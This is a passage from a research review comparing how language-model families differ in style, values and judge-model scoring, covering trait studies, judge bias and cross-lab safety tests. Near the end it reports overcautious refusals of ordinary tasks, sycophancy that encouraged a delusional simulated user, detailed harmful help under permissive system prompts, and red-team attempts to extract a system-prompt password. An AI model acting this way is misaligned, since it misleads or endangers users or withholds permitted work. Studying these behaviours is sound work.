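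The newest versions still differ widely. GPT-5.3 Chat wrote short answers with little formatting and was the most casual of the ten, at 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote answers about as long as GPT-4o's, with more formatting and more follow-up questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the longest answers of the three and used the most bold type.

The newest versions differ less in tone. Their friendliness scores range from −0.01 to 0.14, and their enthusiasm scores from −0.05 to 0.12. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the outlier among all ten models, with scores of 0.48 on friendliness, 0.47 on politeness and 0.36 on enthusiasm. A second judge disagreed about its politeness.

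Gemini 2.5 Pro also complimented users' prompts far more than GPT-4o did, and GPT-5 Chat somewhat more. The other eight models all scored between −0.10 and 0.03. Findeis and colleagues describe this as convergence across the families, and the compliment scores support this. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the excessively flattering ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, so a score near zero means a model is about as complimentary as the November 2024 version.

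Compliments are also the mildest form of flattery. Agreeing with a user who is wrong is more serious, and every model scored within 0.02 of zero on that trait. This is weak evidence of good behavior. In the larger sample of Chatbot Arena answers, the judge found the trait applicable to about 5% of pairs, so even a model that always agreed with mistaken users could not have scored much above 0.05 on similar prompts. Researchers need prompts that contain mistakes to measure this kind of flattery.

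### A tournament of 144 traits

Krishna and colleagues took their method from research on how training changes a model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt characters such as a sarcastic assistant or a loving one. They distrusted self-reports and wanted to see every change in a model's manner, including unintended ones.

One method has the model privately choose between two randomly drawn traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", before it answers an ordinary user's prompt. The judge then records whichever trait it recognizes in the answer as the winner.

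Krishna and colleagues ran 10,256 of these contests on each of nine models: GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini. They used a base version of GLM-4.5 Air as the judge, which lacks the later training that shapes an assistant's manner. They chose it because they expected it to have fewer biases.

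The nine models' rankings of the 144 traits look similar. Across the 36 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.636 (Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini) to 0.906 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1), with a mean of 0.763. Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and none ranked it lower than ninth. All nine ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" in their bottom 15.

The models agree less about the middle of the ranking. Krishna and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each trait's nine ranks, which is small when the models agree. Random rankings of 144 traits would typically give a standard deviation of about 42.

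| Position by average rank | Mean standard deviation of ranks | Example traits |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 100–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

Some traits in the middle come close to the random value, at 36.8 for "poetic", 34.9 for "contemplative" and 31.1 for "playful". Krishna and colleagues conclude that developers have converged on a structured, analytical assistant, and that what people call a model's personality lies in these middle traits.

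Any such data would show part of this pattern, because a trait can only have an extreme average rank if most models rank it near that extreme. Models must therefore agree fairly closely on the traits at either end. The middle traits also have similar ratings, so chance can easily reorder them. Each trait appears in about 142 contests, and for a trait that wins half of them the standard error is about 29 Elo points, enough to move it past several neighboring traits. But chance should affect all the middle traits about equally, so it does not readily explain why "poetic" varies so much more than their average of 22.5.

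A mean correlation of 0.763 also requires less agreement than it seems to. If two models agreed on which 72 traits were the better half of the list but ordered the traits within each half at random, their expected correlation would be 0.75. Such broad agreement is easy to reach on a list that includes both "precise" and "practical" and "foolish" and "sycophantic".

Results from Maiya and colleagues suggest that the agreement isn't automatic, however. Their three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had an average rank correlation of only 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training toward the same characters. The correlation among the nine models that Krishna and colleagues tested falls between those values, closer to the higher one. The comparison is loose, because the number of contests differs and less capable models may choose more erratically. Krishna and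 colleagues also don't report a repeat run of a single model, which would make the comparison firmer by showing how high the correlation can go given random variation.

### Whether Grok, Qwen and Ministral are more creative

Krishna and colleagues compared styles by averaging the Elo scores within two groups of traits. The "Assistant" group includes systematic, precise, factual and practical. The "Creative" group includes poetic, playful, humorous and sarcastic. Every model scored higher on the Assistant group. GPT-5.1 had the lowest Creative average, 757, which means a typical creative trait would beat a trait with the neutral score of 1000 only about 20% of the time. Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 and Ministral had the highest Creative averages, close to 1000.

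A model that chose between the two traits at random would give every trait a score near 1000. Because no model prefers the Creative group, that model would rank among the most "creative" in the study. The same would happen if a model ignored the instruction or if the judge could not tell from its answers which trait it chose. Krishna and colleagues found that models with higher Creative scores also had scores clustered more tightly around 1000, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They interpret this as a more neutral identity in which creative traits appear about as often as assistant-like ones, but weak preferences of any kind would produce the same result.

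Some evidence suggests a real difference in style. Krishna and colleagues looked for the groups of traits that account for most of the variation between models, and found that the models furthest from the norm tended to be more poetic and humorous. Indecision alone would push all the low-ranked traits toward the middle, not poetic and humorous in particular. A better test would have judges compare the models' responses to open writing tasks that don't name any traits.

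### Choosing a trait and showing one

The trait a model chooses may differ from its default character for at least two reasons. First, the task may favor one trait. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, "structured" is a more sensible choice than "poetic", whatever the model's default character. Second, trait names carry approval or disapproval, so a model that regularly flatters its users could still avoid picking "sycophantic" from a list.

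The two studies can be partly checked against each other because both compared a model called GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o. In the tournament, the trait "structured" ranked ninth for GPT-4o and first for GPT-5.1. But in the answers that Findeis and colleagues collected, where nobody asked for a trait, GPT-5.1 Chat used much less structured formatting than GPT-4o (strength −0.63).

The contradiction may be only partial. An answer can have a clear structure without headings or lists, and the Chat version may differ from the GPT-5.1 that Krishna and colleagues used. But the same contradiction appears with the most similar pair in the tournament, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Findeis and colleagues did not score Haiku's answers, but they scored those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation, at −0.04 for verbosity and 0.32 for bold and italic type. GPT-5.1 Chat scored −0.85 and −0.50. Two models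 can apparently make nearly the same choices from a list of traits and still write answers that look quite different.

The judge adds another uncertainty because it has to pick one of the two traits even when the answer shows neither. An answer with numbered steps looks "structured" whatever the model intended, while traits like "patient" or "loyal" may not be visible in a single reply. In such cases, the result reflects how the model's ordinary writing looks to the judge. That would bring the method closer to measuring default character, but only for traits that are visible in writing.

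Maiya and colleagues used three versions of the instruction, which could help to separate these explanations. In one, the model had to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, in another the trait that felt most like it, and in the third a trait at random. A model that followed the random instruction would show no preferences. If its ranking stayed the same under that instruction, the scores could not reflect a deliberate preference. Krishna and colleagues report only one ranking for each model, so their results do not allow this comparison.

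Their use of cheaper models further limits the conclusions, because "cheaper" meant different things for different developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a model from a larger tier, Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.1 replaced a later version, GPT-5.2. Ministral has 14 billion parameters and Qwen3 has 235 billion. Ministral's high Creative score could come from Mistral's training or from the model's size. Size cannot fully explain the group's high scores, since Qwen3 scored high too, but separating the two explanations for Mistral would require testing a larger Mistral model.

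### VibeCheck and the search for unlisted traits

Both studies begin with a list of traits, so they can only find differences that somebody thought to include. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the list instead. Their system compares two models at a time, and they call each distinguishing trait a "vibe".

The search starts with about 20 prompts and both models' answers. GPT-4o reads them in small batches and proposes scales on which the answers differ, such as tone, from formal to friendly. The system merges overlapping scales and keeps about ten. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then score new pairs of answers on each scale. They give 1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are equal or the scale doesn't apply. Each judge scores every pair twice, once in each order, and its score counts as 0 if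 the order changes its decision.

Dunlap and colleagues keep a trait if the judges agree on it (a kappa of at least 0.2) and it separates the models. They measure separation by averaging the votes over all the pairs, and they discard traits whose average is less than 0.05 from zero. This average equals strength for the same votes, since both are wins minus losses divided by the total.

Dunlap and colleagues next fit a simple statistical model that uses the surviving traits to predict which language model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then reads the pairs that the statistical model got wrong, whose differences the current list does not capture, and proposes new traits. The cycle repeats, but after three to five rounds, new traits hardly improved the predictions.

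VibeCheck first tests its system against an earlier study in which 200 annotators compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and identified ten characteristic differences. The system recovered most of them, including ChatGPT's formality, length and lack of emotion. It missed ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts and its narrow focus on the literal question. The models that proposed and judged the differences could detect style from the text alone, but detecting an invented fact requires outside knowledge.

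The best-known result concerns models that developers have long since replaced. In 2024, voters on Chatbot Arena rated Meta's Llama 3 70B about as highly as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on standard tests of ability. In VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, gave more examples and used more bold and italic type. It also commented less on ethics and its own limitations, and used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. Using these traits, they identified which model had written an answer about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a fixed list of ten common traits. They predicted voters' preferences about 61% of the time, no real improvement on the fixed list.

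Identification was much easier on narrower tasks. On math problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 405B had solved correctly, five traits distinguished the two models 97% of the time. Llama put its steps under headings and explained them at length, while GPT-4o wrote more briefly and used more notation. For image captions, the figure was 99%, because GPT-4V told stories about people's moods while Gemini 1.5 Flash described what was in the picture. These percentages measure how consistent a habit is rather than how much it matters, since a single formatting quirk that appears in every answer will identify a model almost perfectly.

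The main weakness of automatic discovery, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge, is that the list of traits changes from one run to the next. Findeis and colleagues used VibeCheck to compare GPT-5.3 Chat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-4o, each in a separate run. The three runs returned 21 traits under 19 names, with none worded identically across runs, so the results could not be combined in one table. With a fixed list, the results could be compared, and the same inexpensive judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the three models for verbosity in the same order as the main study.

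Discovering traits is more useful for deciding what to put on the list. Findeis and colleagues took several of their 40 traits from VibeCheck, including rhetorical questions, personal pronouns and mathematical notation. When they ran VibeCheck on human preference data, it also proposed completeness and technical complexity, which their list does not cover.

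## How far can a judge model's scores be trusted?

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the strength scores for Claude, GPT and Gemini. Findeis and colleagues then repeated the scoring with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The table shows both judges' scores for three GPT models, with the Gemini judge's score first in each cell.

| Trait | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5.1 Chat | GPT-5.3 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.74 |
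| Confident statements | 0.13 / −0.18 | −0.12 / 0.44 | 0.01 / 0.22 |
| Creative and original | 0.13 / 0.64 | −0.05 / −0.10 | 0.07 / 0.58 |
| Verbose | 0.23 / 0.22 | −0.85 / −0.85 | −0.58 / −0.68 |
| Ends with a question | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.16 / 0.21 |
| Compliments the prompt | 0.20 / 0.26 | −0.10 / −0.13 | 0.00 / −0.02 |

The Gemini judge rates GPT-5.1 Chat about as casual as GPT-4o and slightly less confident, while the Claude judge rates it much more casual and clearly more confident. But the two judges' scores for complimenting the prompt never differ by more than 0.06.

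The judges agree most on features that a reader can point to in the text, such as compliments, closing questions and length. Casualness and confidence have no single marker, so the scores depend on what each judge counts as casual or confident. A short answer with no hedging could count as confident because it admits no doubt, or as unconfident because it asserts so little. That may be why the Gemini judge rated the wordy GPT-5 Chat as more confident than the terse GPT-5.1 Chat, while the Claude judge rated them the other way round.

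The judges also have to decide when a trait applies. A strength of 0.63 means Claude Haiku 4.5 called one answer more casual in at least 63% of pairs. On a larger set of Chatbot Arena answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 12% of pairs. The judges may often agree on which answer is more casual but disagree on whether the difference is worth recording. Some of their agreement is also trivial. Both scored offensive language near zero because the answers contained hardly any.

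The order of the models is more dependable than their scores. The two judges' rankings of all ten models had a median correlation of 0.83 across traits. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 0.93 by resampling one judge's votes. When both judges found that a model differed significantly from GPT-4o on a trait, they agreed on the direction 95.5% of the time.

### Testing for bias toward the judge's own family

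A Gemini judge might score Gemini models higher on a trait than another judge does because it favors them, or because it scores every model higher on that trait. To distinguish between these explanations, Findeis and colleagues used the GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, as a baseline.

On politeness, for example, the Gemini judge scored the Gemini models an average of 0.40 higher than the Claude judge did. But it also scored the GPT models 0.30 higher, so only 0.10 of the gap is specific to the Gemini models. It scored the Claude models 0.12 higher, which is 0.18 less than for the GPT models. If each judge favors its own family, the difference for the Gemini models should be larger than the difference for the GPT models, and the difference for the Claude models should be smaller, as they are here.

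Averaged over all 40 traits, the results were +0.025 for Gemini and −0.016 for Claude. Both have the sign expected from own-family bias, but they are tiny because larger effects on individual traits cancel out. Ignoring sign, the typical effect on a single trait was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude. The effect was significant on 17 of the 40 traits for Gemini and 13 for Claude.

The largest effect, +0.54 for Gemini on "provides conclusions without full reasoning", doesn't look like favoritism. The Gemini judge hardly used this trait, scoring every model between −0.01 and 0.05. The effect comes from the Claude judge, which rated GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.3 Chat as often skipping the reasoning and the Gemini models as seldom doing so. Findeis and colleagues caution that they cannot distinguish a judge's preference for its own family from a different interpretation of the trait.

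Changing the judge typically shifts the gap between two families on one trait by about 0.1. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini versions differ by at most 0.15 on friendliness, which is too close to 0.1 to be convincing. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 Chat in their use of bold and italic type is much larger, at 1.11 with one judge and 1.19 with the other.

### Checking the judge against people

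Two judge models can agree and both be wrong, so Findeis and colleagues also compared judge models with people. Two of the authors labeled 101 pairs of answers for ten traits without seeing the judge's votes. For each trait, they decided whether it applied and, if so, which answer showed more of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, voting once as it did for the published scores, matched their combined labels 80% of the time on whether a trait applied and 88% on which answer showed more of it. Guessing would give 50%. Requiring several votes to be unanimous raised the 88% to 95% but tripled the cost.

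Agreement varied widely around the average, depending on the trait. The judge picked the same answer as the raters 95% of the time for verbosity, 89% for structured formatting and 84% for confidence, but only 64% for factual correctness. The raters agreed with each other on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. When people disagree this much, confidence needs a clearer definition before anyone can call a judge accurate at measuring it.

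The 88% figure probably overstates the judge's reliability. When the raters chose opposite answers, the researchers treated the trait as not applicable, which removed some of the hardest cases. They also did not include casual language among the ten traits or run the same check on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the human labels cannot be used to determine which judge was right about GPT-5.1 Chat.

A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several sets of answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching experts' preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on problems with objectively correct answers.

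### Self-preference, length and position

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, and a judge can also favor answers from its model family. One likely mechanism is familiarity, since a judge can usually predict text from related models more easily. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They had a judge from each family choose the better answer in every pairing of the four families, over 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability per text fragment to answers from their own family as to answers from other families.

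A judge may also favor its own family's answers because they are better. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. But Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest, so Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average.

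Adjusting for how probable the judge found each answer reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, since some other quality could make an answer both predictable and good.

Other studies have found less consistent effects. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in Claude and GPT judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favored its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. All these judges assessed overall quality, so the effect on a trait such as friendliness could differ.

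Judge models may prefer longer answers partly because they are trained on human ratings, which also favor length. In a set of 10,000 comparisons, Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly raters favored the more verbose answer and found a strength of 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.37 for non-experts, and 0.30 to 0.32 for experts. Newer judges may be less biased toward length. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions.

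For trait scores, the bigger risk is that an answer's length affects how a judge scores its other traits. Gemini 2.5 Flash's votes for factual correctness correlated with its votes for verbosity, examples and structured formatting. Findeis and colleagues think this link is often real but that the judge may exaggerate it. The Gemini judge also scored all three Gemini versions, which wrote the longest answers, above the other seven models on factual correctness, while the Claude judge ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first. Neither result is good evidence about accuracy, especially since the Gemini judge agreed with people less often on factual correctness than on any other trait.

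Position bias means a judge favors the first or second answer because of where it appears. Order seems to matter most when the judge has little other basis for choosing. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with reference answers. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed were right 60% to 69% of the time, while those that flipped were right 47% to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

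The size and direction of position bias depend on the task as well as the judge. On chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found a bias of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, meaning it chose one position about 62.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041. But when Haiku compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 794 of its 908 order-sensitive verdicts favored the summary shown second, and only one favored the first. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

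Repeating a comparison in the same order does not expose position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 in the study by Norman and colleagues, so it repeated its biased choices. Findeis and colleagues randomized the order, which stops the bias from favoring one model, but the bias still pulls scores toward zero. If a quarter of a judge's votes followed position alone, they would split evenly between the models, and a true strength of 0.40 would appear as 0.30.

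### Remedies and their limits

Showing each pair in both orders cancels position bias more directly than random ordering, but it doubles the number of judgments and produces many ties. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed, and they counted each reversed pair as a tie. Random error alone could not produce so many reversals. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so its choices must often have depended on position.

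Counting reversals as ties also discards any real preference on those pairs. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the own-family effect was 21.1 points rather than 6.7. The stable pairs are a selected group and come disproportionately from some judges, so the higher figure is not a better estimate. Changing the order does not correct for self-preference or for disagreement about what "casual" means.

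A panel of judges from rival families can dilute one family's self-preference if its membership is balanced. When Awuni and colleagues replaced a balanced four-family panel with one in which a judge came from the same family as one of the two contestants, 18.5% of outcomes changed. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

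Averaging judges' scores can also hide a disagreement about meaning. The two judges' scores for GPT-5.1 Chat's casual language, 0.03 and 0.63, average to 0.33, which is close to neither. Reporting each judge separately is more informative. It can also be difficult to find a neutral judge. Findeis and colleagues avoided a GPT judge because it would have been related to GPT-4o, the reference model in every pair.

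Barring judges from scoring their own family removes the most obvious conflict, but it can leave each family with different judges. Suppose only Gemini scores Claude models, and only Claude scores Gemini models. If the Claude judge rates all text as more casual than the Gemini judge does, the Gemini models will look more casual for that reason alone. If every judge scores every family, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues, researchers can estimate such differences before they set aside the own-family scores. And if familiarity causes self-preference, a judge might also favor another developer's model that writes similarly.

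Krishna and colleagues used a judge with little post-training, the base version of GLM-4.5 Air, and left the GLM family out of their comparison. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) gives this choice some support by identifying a judge's post-training data as one influence on self-preference. But a base model might still favor familiar answers. Krishna and colleagues also note that models with no post-training are hard to find, and that hidden bias in the judge may have affected their results. Less post-training may remove one source of bias, but only a comparison with human labels can show whether the judge correctly identifies traits such as "poetic" or "patient".

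### Whether a correlation comes from the models or the judges

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Nick Osterbur reports a study in which a panel of three judges scored more than 50 models in six contexts. He combined the scores for depth and authenticity into "sophistication", and those for transgression, aggression, tribalism and grandiosity into "disinhibition". Models with higher sophistication scores tended to have higher disinhibition scores, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.72. Osterbur concludes that more sophisticated models behave in a more disinhibited way.

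The judges could also have produced this correlation. A judge may score a vivid, unhedged answer as both deep and aggressive. Suppose the two traits are unrelated, but the judge's general impression of a model raises or lowers both scores. If that impression varies as much between models as each trait does, the scores will have a correlation of 0.5, within the range Osterbur found. Using three judges does not help if they share that impression.

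Osterbur's best evidence against this explanation comes from tests that do not depend on his judges. Sophistication correlated at 0.80 with scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and at 0.88 with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. He also reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for disinhibition. A consistent bias in the judges could still produce these results, though random errors would not. If more capable models write more vividly, and judges score vivid writing higher on both traits, then both scores will rise with capability. Osterbur also formed his hypothesis after noticing the pattern in charts of the judges' scores, so a new set of models and prompts would test it better.

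Three further checks could separate the explanations. One judge could score sophistication on half the prompts while a judge from another family scores disinhibition on the rest, so that an impression of one answer could not affect both scores. If the correlation disappeared, it probably came from the judging. If it remained, vivid writing might still be raising both judges' scores, so researchers could rewrite the answers in a plain style, without changing their claims or proposals, and see whether the disinhibition scores fell. People could also use written definitions to count specific acts, such as insults or encouragement to break rules. If more capable models did these things more often, the correlation would be much harder to attribute to the judges.

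## Which values and whose wishes do the families favor when they conflict?

Most traits that judge models score concern how an answer is written, but researchers can also compare what models recommend when a request sets two reasonable values against each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with over 300,000 requests in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They mainly wanted to find gaps in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

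### From a pair of values to a score

Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that earlier Anthropic research had identified in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3 write a user's question that forced a choice between the two values. Neutral questions put little pressure on a model, so the researchers also generated two versions of each question, one slanted toward each value. In one question from the collection, a user requests a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. After discarding refusals and incomplete text, the researchers had over 410,000 questions, about 300,000 of which differed enough to draw different behavior.

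Twelve models answered them: five Claude versions from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Opus, five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the process with an example in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog. A user asks whether an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge low-income communities less, which pits social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 first writes a scale for each value, describing seven possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). A judge model then places all twelve answers on both scales. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for equity-based pricing, which belongs near the top of the equity scale, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

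The disagreement score for a question is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the five Claude models and Gemini all scored 5 on social equity, and the five OpenAI models and Grok all scored 2. Every score would be 1.5 from the mean of 3.5, so the standard deviation would be 1.5. If the scores for business effectiveness varied less, D would also be 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. If eleven models instead scored 3 and one scored 6, D would be only 0.83. The formula therefore tends to select questions that divide the models into sizable groups. Since ten of the twelve models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, a split between those two developers can easily reach the threshold.

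On more than 220,000 questions, at least two models differed substantially, and on more than 70,000 the disagreement was widespread. Zhang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, leaving 43,960 high-disagreement questions for comparing the models' values.

Claude 4 Opus compared each answer with the other eleven and named the values it distinctively expressed. Software matched each named value to the closest of 26 categories, and each match added one to the answering model's count for that category. For example, if Claude 4 Opus named "fair access" in an answer to the pricing question, the model that wrote it might gain a point for social equity and justice.

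### The family patterns

Claude models often expressed the values of ethical responsibility and of intellectual integrity and objectivity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed this pattern most strongly. OpenAI models more often expressed the values of efficiency and resource optimization, and of professional and technical excellence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking.

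The Claude and OpenAI patterns each come from five models, while the other two come from one model each and may not hold for the whole family. Zhang and colleagues' key findings group Grok with the OpenAI models on efficiency, while their detailed results group it with Gemini on emotional depth. Both could be true, because a model can have high counts in several categories.

Three categories showed no clear family pattern: business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, and social equity and justice. Individual models still differed a great deal, and some expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as another. The pricing question sets business effectiveness against social equity, so the contrast between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 on that question doesn't show that Claude models generally favor equity or that OpenAI models generally favor profit.

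Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, answers whose value scores differed by at least four points from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 produced the most because it complied with requests that most models resisted, including one for a shocking comedy routine about suicide. It also told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, while GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the second most, often because it refused requests that other models treated as harmless.

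### Why disagreement predicted specification violations

Zhang and colleagues report that violations of a model spec were 5 to 13 times as common in high-disagreement scenarios. This result concerns only the five OpenAI models and OpenAI's spec, which was the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the spec and labeled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer counted as a failure unless a majority found it compliant.

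| Source of 1,000 sampled scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The "5 times" figure is the ratio of the last row to the first (5.1% to 1.1%, or 4.6 times). The "13 times" figure comes from comparing how often all five OpenAI models failed in the scenarios where they disagreed most (9.7%) and least (0.7%).

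When five models give very different answers, it should be more likely that at least one complies with the spec, so Zhang and colleagues suspect the spec when all five fail. For example, under OpenAI's spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. If a researcher asks for something risky, a model may break the safety rule by helping or the rule about good intentions by refusing.

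Some scenarios may be hard, which would produce both disagreement and violations even if the spec didn't contradict itself. The failure rate also depends on how the judges' votes are combined. It rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as a failure, and pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. The ratios are therefore better evidence that disagreement helps locate problem cases than of how often OpenAI's models break the spec. They don't show whether Claude, Gemini or Grok would do better at following specs written for them.

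### Why the value counts exaggerate everyday differences

The value counts come only from questions on which the models disagreed widely, so they probably overstate how much the models differ in ordinary conversations. Suppose Claude stresses ethical responsibility in 60% of its answers to these questions and GPT does so in 30%, with no difference elsewhere. If such questions made up 1% of ordinary conversations, the overall gap would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 30. The real share is unknown but probably small, since the questions were written to force a conflict and many were then slanted to make it worse. Counting only distinctive values exaggerates the contrast further, because a value that all twelve answers express equally adds nothing to any model's count.

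Anthropic also helped compare its own models with its rivals'. The lead author belonged to the Anthropic Fellows Program, and two of the other four authors worked at Anthropic. Claude models supplied the list of values, wrote about two thirds of the questions, and did most of the judging. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list is skewed toward values Claude already expresses and that Claude judges may add further bias. The scoring prompt also labeled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, so a judge could have favored its own family's answers even without recognizing their style.

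The choice of labels matters too. "Ethical responsibility" sounds like praise, but another judge might call some of the same answers preachy. Anthropic's involvement evidently didn't keep examples unflattering to Claude out of the paper. Three Claude models declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's late father, and three declined to just provide code for a sorting assignment. Still, an independent group using a different list of values might have found different family patterns.

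### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models through the API. The models were Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Several of the tests bear on whether a model follows the wishes of the user or those of the company that wrote the system prompt.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a version of Claude Opus 4 played users in elaborate simulated situations based on 250 starting instructions. A separate Claude judge scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, without being told which model it was scoring.

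Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with or praising users more than the facts warranted. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed delusional. It usually questioned the belief and suggested help at first, then became encouraging after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. This was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which come from different families.

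The models ranked differently on cooperation with harmful requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, weapons or attacks when a system prompt encouraged it. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. A model can therefore resist dangerous requests and still go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, as Opus 4 did.

In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Human testers had found sequences of messages that pushed OpenAI's models into breaking their instructions, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. The Claude models kept to the system prompt best, slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the others. OpenAI notes that this is unsurprising, because the messages targeted weaknesses in its own models. In a simpler test, the user tried to extract a password from the system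 prompt, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly.

Neither company's results consistently favored its own models. Bowman and colleagues rated o3 equal to or better than Claude overall, and OpenAI placed Claude first on conflicting instructions. Both warn against precise comparisons. Bowman and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in a harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of conversations. The researchers doubt that this changed the sycophancy results much.

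Findings differ on which model family refuses most. On high-disagreement questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models declined potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, usually with an explanation or an alternative, while o3 gave the most refusals without elaboration. Bowman and colleagues counted only inappropriate refusals and found them in about 4% of conversations with o3 and under 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. When OpenAI asked difficult factual questions without letting models search the web, Claude declined up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. These rates measure caution about harm, errors of judgment, and unwillingness to guess, respectively. A model that refuses more also isn't necessarily less sycophantic. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 Gemini answers and found that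 whether a model refused explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy scores.

### Head-to-head tests of sycophancy

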